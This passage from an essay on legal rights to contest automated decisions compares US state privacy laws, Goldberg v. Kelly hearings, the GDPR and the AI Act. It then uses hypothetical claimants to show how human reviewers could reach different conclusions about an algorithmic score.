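People who receive welfare benefits have much stronger rights. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. The official who decides must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them. Recipients therefore have something close to a right to a justification before they lose the money.

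### Appeals under state law

Several states have recently gone further than federal law in regulating private companies. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets a consumer question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision. The company must give the reason for the result and, if feasible, tell her what she could have done to get a different one. She can also review the data the company used and, if they were wrong, have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

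The first part of this right provides an explanation and advice on recourse, and the last part closely resembles the test for wrong inputs that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. The Minnesota law does not entitle people to a new decision if their data were correct but the model misjudged their case. Yaojun, the vegan with too much iron, could not get a re-evaluation by correcting his record, because his diet was recorded accurately.

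California's rules on automated decisions require companies that already use such systems to comply by 1 January 2027. Consumers will be able to ask about the logic of a system and the outcome it produced for them, and to opt out of significant automated decisions. A company need not offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a qualified human with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider the information the consumer submits, but the rules do not specify how convincing that information has to be.

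In 2024, Colorado passed the best-known state law giving people a right to appeal automated decisions. It would have let them appeal adverse decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Minnesota and California laws do not bind public authorities, and both exempt much of ordinary bank lending. Neither would help Nadia, and many loan applicants would have only Regulation B to rely on.

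### What each regime provides

| Regime | Information on the logic | Reasons for the outcome | Human review | Power to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | An explanation of the result; no clear duty to justify it | Yes, by the institution | Implied by the right to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 (reliably from December 2027) | The system's role | The decision's "main elements" | No | No |
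| German social law | Not under the Social Code, but the GDPR also applies | Yes, in fact and law | Yes, by the authority and then a court | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | Yes | "Information about" the decision | Yes, by the organisation | Implied by the right to contest |
| US credit law | No | The principal reasons, but no defence of them | No | No |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* hearings | No | Yes, with the evidence | Yes, before payments stop | Yes |
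| Minnesota privacy law | No | The reason for the result | Not required | Re-evaluation if the data were wrong |
| California rules (from January 2027) | Yes | The outcome, with no duty to justify it | Only if the company offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Yes, in such an appeal |

The rules written specifically for automated decisions mostly entitle people to an explanation. Public authorities also have older duties to give something closer to a justification, which a reviewer can test. A person refused by a private company therefore often learns more about the software than about whether the refusal was right.

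Laws that grant a right to contest a decision rarely specify what the reviewer has to ask. If Nadia could rely only on a right like the one in Article 22(3), one reviewer might ask whether the software worked as intended, find that it did, and confirm the score of 0.71. Another might correct the entries about her electricity and her brother's parcels, get 0.38, and restore the payment. A third might disregard both scores and ask whether the authority has shown that she lives with a partner.

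The first two reviewers would disagree about Nadia. The second and third could disagree about another claimant, whose record is accurate and whose score stays at 0.71 although there is no other evidence of a partner. All three could say they gave the claimant a human review and let her contest the decision.
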